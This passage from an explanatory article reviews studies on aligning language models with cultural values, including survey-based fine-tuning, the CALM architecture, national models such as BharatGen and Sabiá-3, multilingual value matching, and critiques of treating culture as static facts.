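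One test question asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 to 10. The tuned model answered 1, meaning never, for all 1,544 respondents, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. The model therefore misrepresented Kenyan opinion, which is a failure in a tool for predicting opinions. But an assistant that gives advice needs a fixed limit on this question, because few people would want it to be more tolerant of domestic violence when it advises Kenyans.

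### When every country gets the same answer

Zhang, Xu and Zhang measured another kind of loss, the loss of differences between people from different countries. They tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked the models to answer as other people from the same countries, on the same topics. Tuning raised the models' match with people's answers by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

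The researchers also compared the answers each model gave for people from different countries. On a scale where 0 means the answers were identical, real people's answers scored 37.9. The models' answers scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning, and all scored below 11 afterwards. Tuning had brought the models' answers closer to people's overall, but those answers hardly depended on which country each person came from.

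This can happen because many countries share the same most common answer. A model that always gives that answer will often be right, so its average score will rise even if it has learned nothing about how the countries differ. After tuning, some models used barely more than one answer per question on average, whereas people used 3.6.

The tuned models didn't always choose the most common answer. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54 percent of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "not very much". The researchers suggest that the models were defaulting to a cautious middle option. Even under the study's scoring, which gives partial credit for close answers, "somewhat" would have scored slightly higher.

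Both studies tuned each model on all the countries together and told it whom to imitate. Training a separate copy for each country might preserve more of the differences between them. When Oh and colleagues trained separate copies on people's ratings of chatbot answers, accuracy rose by less than five points on average, and the copies stayed close to the original model.

### A component that represents culture

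In *CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the researchers changed the structure of the model as well as its training data. They wanted it to work out the relevant culture from what a user writes. In their example, a user from Varanasi in India asks for food recommendations, and an assistant without this ability suggests beef. CALM is meant to avoid such mistakes in four steps:

1. It separates the content of a request from two kinds of cultural information. One is explicit, such as idioms and titles, and the other is implicit, such as tone and formality.
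2. Training moves the model's internal representations of texts from the same culture closer together and pushes those from different cultures apart.
3. Small specialised networks process this information along three dimensions: how much people leave unsaid, how they manage relationships, and what they consider appropriate.
4. After drafting an answer, the system infers a culture from the draft. If this doesn't match its original estimate closely enough, it revises the estimate and answers again.

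Shen and colleagues tested CALM on four tasks. The scores are out of 100, though the measures differ between tasks:

| Task | CALM | Best other system listed |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether statements about cultures are true | 89.1 | 93.1 (GPT-4) |
| Telling apart the values in answers from different languages | 23.0 | 18.7 (UniVaR) |
| Recognising hate speech as people in five countries judge it | 83.7 | 78.2 (GPT-4) |
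| Recognising social stereotypes | 85.3 | 82.8 (BERT) |

The hate speech task is the most relevant to adapting to a community because it used the judgements of people in Australia, Britain, the United States, South Africa and Singapore. But the researchers trained CALM for each task, which makes comparisons with general models hard to interpret. On the stereotype task, BERT, a much older and smaller model that was also trained for the task, scored 18 points higher than GPT-4o. CALM beat BERT by only 2.5 points, so most of its lead over GPT-4o may come from task-specific training rather than from its cultural components.

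The main results also don't include a score for Qwen3-32B, the general model on which the researchers built CALM, on its own. The researchers did test CALM with individual parts removed. Without the part that combines the cultural information, the score for judging statements about cultures fell by nine points, so the added structure seems to help. The researchers credit the design rather than the size of the model, but their results show that size matters too. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the score was 76.8, compared with 89.1 for the full version.

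None of the four tasks compared CALM's answers with what people in a country say they value. Even the values task used answers written by 15 language models. CALM may be better at recognising cultural content, but these tests don't measure whether its advice to the shopkeeper would be closer to her community's values.

### National and regional models

Communications of the ACM's *Aligning AI with Culture* describes three projects that are building models around local languages and needs. In Brazil, Maritaca AI develops Sabiá-3 for Portuguese speakers. India's government launched BharatGen, which released Param 1, a 2.9-billion-parameter model covering 19 Indian language varieties. The Masakhane Research Foundation has more than 1,000 participants from 30 African countries, and local communities manage its research and development.

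The article argues that models of this kind usually represent a culture more accurately, but it doesn't report how their answers compare with local people's values. A local model built from an existing open one, as Masakhane can do with Llama or DeepSeek, may also keep some of the original's tendencies. BharatGen's researchers trained Param 1 from scratch, with 25 percent of the data in Indian languages. They say these languages usually make up about 0.01 percent of the data in large mainstream models. A much larger share of local text should improve a model's command of local languages, but it won't necessarily bring the model's values closer to those of the people who speak them.

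*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tests whether multilingual models are also multicultural. The researchers asked three Gemma models from Google and three OpenAI models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, to imagine surveying people about topics such as work, family and religion. They wrote the prompts in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese without naming a country, so the language was the only clue to whose views the model should describe. They then compared the share of imagined people in favour of each position with the share in real surveys.

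In all four languages, Gemma models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values more closely. Among the OpenAI models, this was true only in English, and in Dutch the models with better language skills matched people's values less closely. The closest match between any model and a population was a correlation of only about 0.4.

Five of the six models were also closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, as were three in Danish, but none were in Portuguese. How consistently a model answered when the researchers repeated a topic predicted its match with people's values better than its language skills did, so some of the mismatch may be noise.

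The evidence on language is mixed. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) finds that the language of a prompt can significantly steer models towards a country's opinions. A better command of a language may therefore help a model reflect a community's values, but developers can't rely on that alone.

### A Western and a Chinese model

A model's country of origin might matter more than its language skills. In *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4 with Baidu's ERNIE Bot, which learned mainly from Chinese text. They wrote 200 prompts about two of Hofstede's dimensions, individualism versus collectivism and power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal).

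In one dilemma, a software engineer has to choose between working on a project that could make her career and helping her team meet a deadline. GPT-4 advised her to put her own project first and give the team a limited amount of time. ERNIE Bot advised her to help the team. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for power distance, while ERNIE Bot scored −0.89 and 0.76. Each model's scores were closer to Hofstede's figures for the country it came from.

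The method has serious weaknesses, so this is weaker evidence for national models than it looks. The researchers asked each question only once, with settings that allow answers to vary. Their method section names ERNIE Bot only as an example of the kind of Chinese model they chose, and they don't give the rule they used to turn answers into scores. Two dimensions also can't show that a model resembles Chinese people in particular, because people in many other countries are collectivist too. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that models of every origin leaned the same way.

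A more convincing test would put the same questions to a regional model and to a general model that has been told the country, then compare both models' answers with those of local people. The regional model would find it harder to outperform the general one if the general model's prompt also described the local norm, since even the small models Arif and colleagues tested usually followed a custom once the prompt stated it.

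### Training on responses from experiments

Oliveira and colleagues want an AI to learn from what people do rather than what they say in surveys. Their onion-soup agents learned from only 300 players, but much larger collections of responses now exist. Ziaei describes work by Kolluri and colleagues (2025), who tuned models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On studies that weren't in the training data, their best model's predictions were 26 percent closer to the distribution of people's responses than the original model's.

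This suggests that training on experiments can help a model predict what people will do or say in new ones. But Ziaei notes that Kolluri and colleagues evaluated their models only on data from the United States, so the result doesn't show whether the method works in other cultures. A model trained this way could still confuse altruists with investors.

Learning more about each person may help more than studying more people. Ziaei also cites a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, who built simulated versions of people from two-hour interviews. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Interviewing a whole country this way would be expensive, but an assistant that serves one person could learn as much over months of ordinary use, which is an argument for modelling individuals.

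### Culture as a list of facts

Most of this research treats culture as something developers can write down in advance, such as a nationality, a set of customs or a table of survey results. *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture* (Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh, 2025) argues that this reduces culture to static stereotypes. The paper also argues that developers who simply collect more "cultural data" never specify what they want a model to align with, so the model's training determines this instead.

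They borrow an example from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A twitch and a wink are the same movement of the eyelid, but a wink communicates something. Similarly, the friend's request for the shopkeeper's money could be an appeal for help, a reminder of an old favour or a test of the friendship. A model that had learned only how much people in her town usually give couldn't distinguish these meanings.

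Orlowski and colleagues conclude that no model is culturally aligned in general, and that a model can only respond well or badly to a particular person in a particular situation. They recommend that developers choose a limited cultural context, work with social scientists and study how people there use the system. They don't test this approach, and it would make models harder to compare than survey scores do. A developer could use surveys to find large errors and ask local people to judge whether the model's advice makes sense.

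Some evidence supports their complaint about isolated facts. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) describes a study of eight models that covered 170 countries and nine topics, including food, religion and currency. All eight treated food much like currency, as if neighbouring countries shared little, and missed the ingredients and cooking methods that countries have in common. The researchers tested only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and only in English, so leading commercial models might do better.

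The study also tested how well six models recommended recipes to simulated users, who were based on real people's breakfast habits. The Llama models, which had captured the similarities between countries relatively well, asked better questions and suggested more suitable recipes. But some of those real people read a sample of the conversations and found the recipes repetitive and full of clichés.

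### Who speaks for the community

A community that wants its own model has to decide whose answers go into it. Communications of the ACM reports that many communities lack the money and technical resources to build one. They can also disagree about who should govern it, what it should contain and who owns the data. A national model may not settle these questions for groups within the country. An Ecuadorian model, for example, could easily average together the answers of the Achuar and Quichua of Conambo.

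Small communities might need less data than these obstacles suggest. Zhang, Xu and Zhang changed their models' answers substantially with survey responses from only 20 people per country. A village could collect that much in a few days, and tuning a small open model costs far less than building one. But with so few people, it matters a great deal who they are. If the lenders in the town that discriminates against its minority chose the 20, the model would learn the lenders' view of the custom, and its users would mistake that for the town's view.
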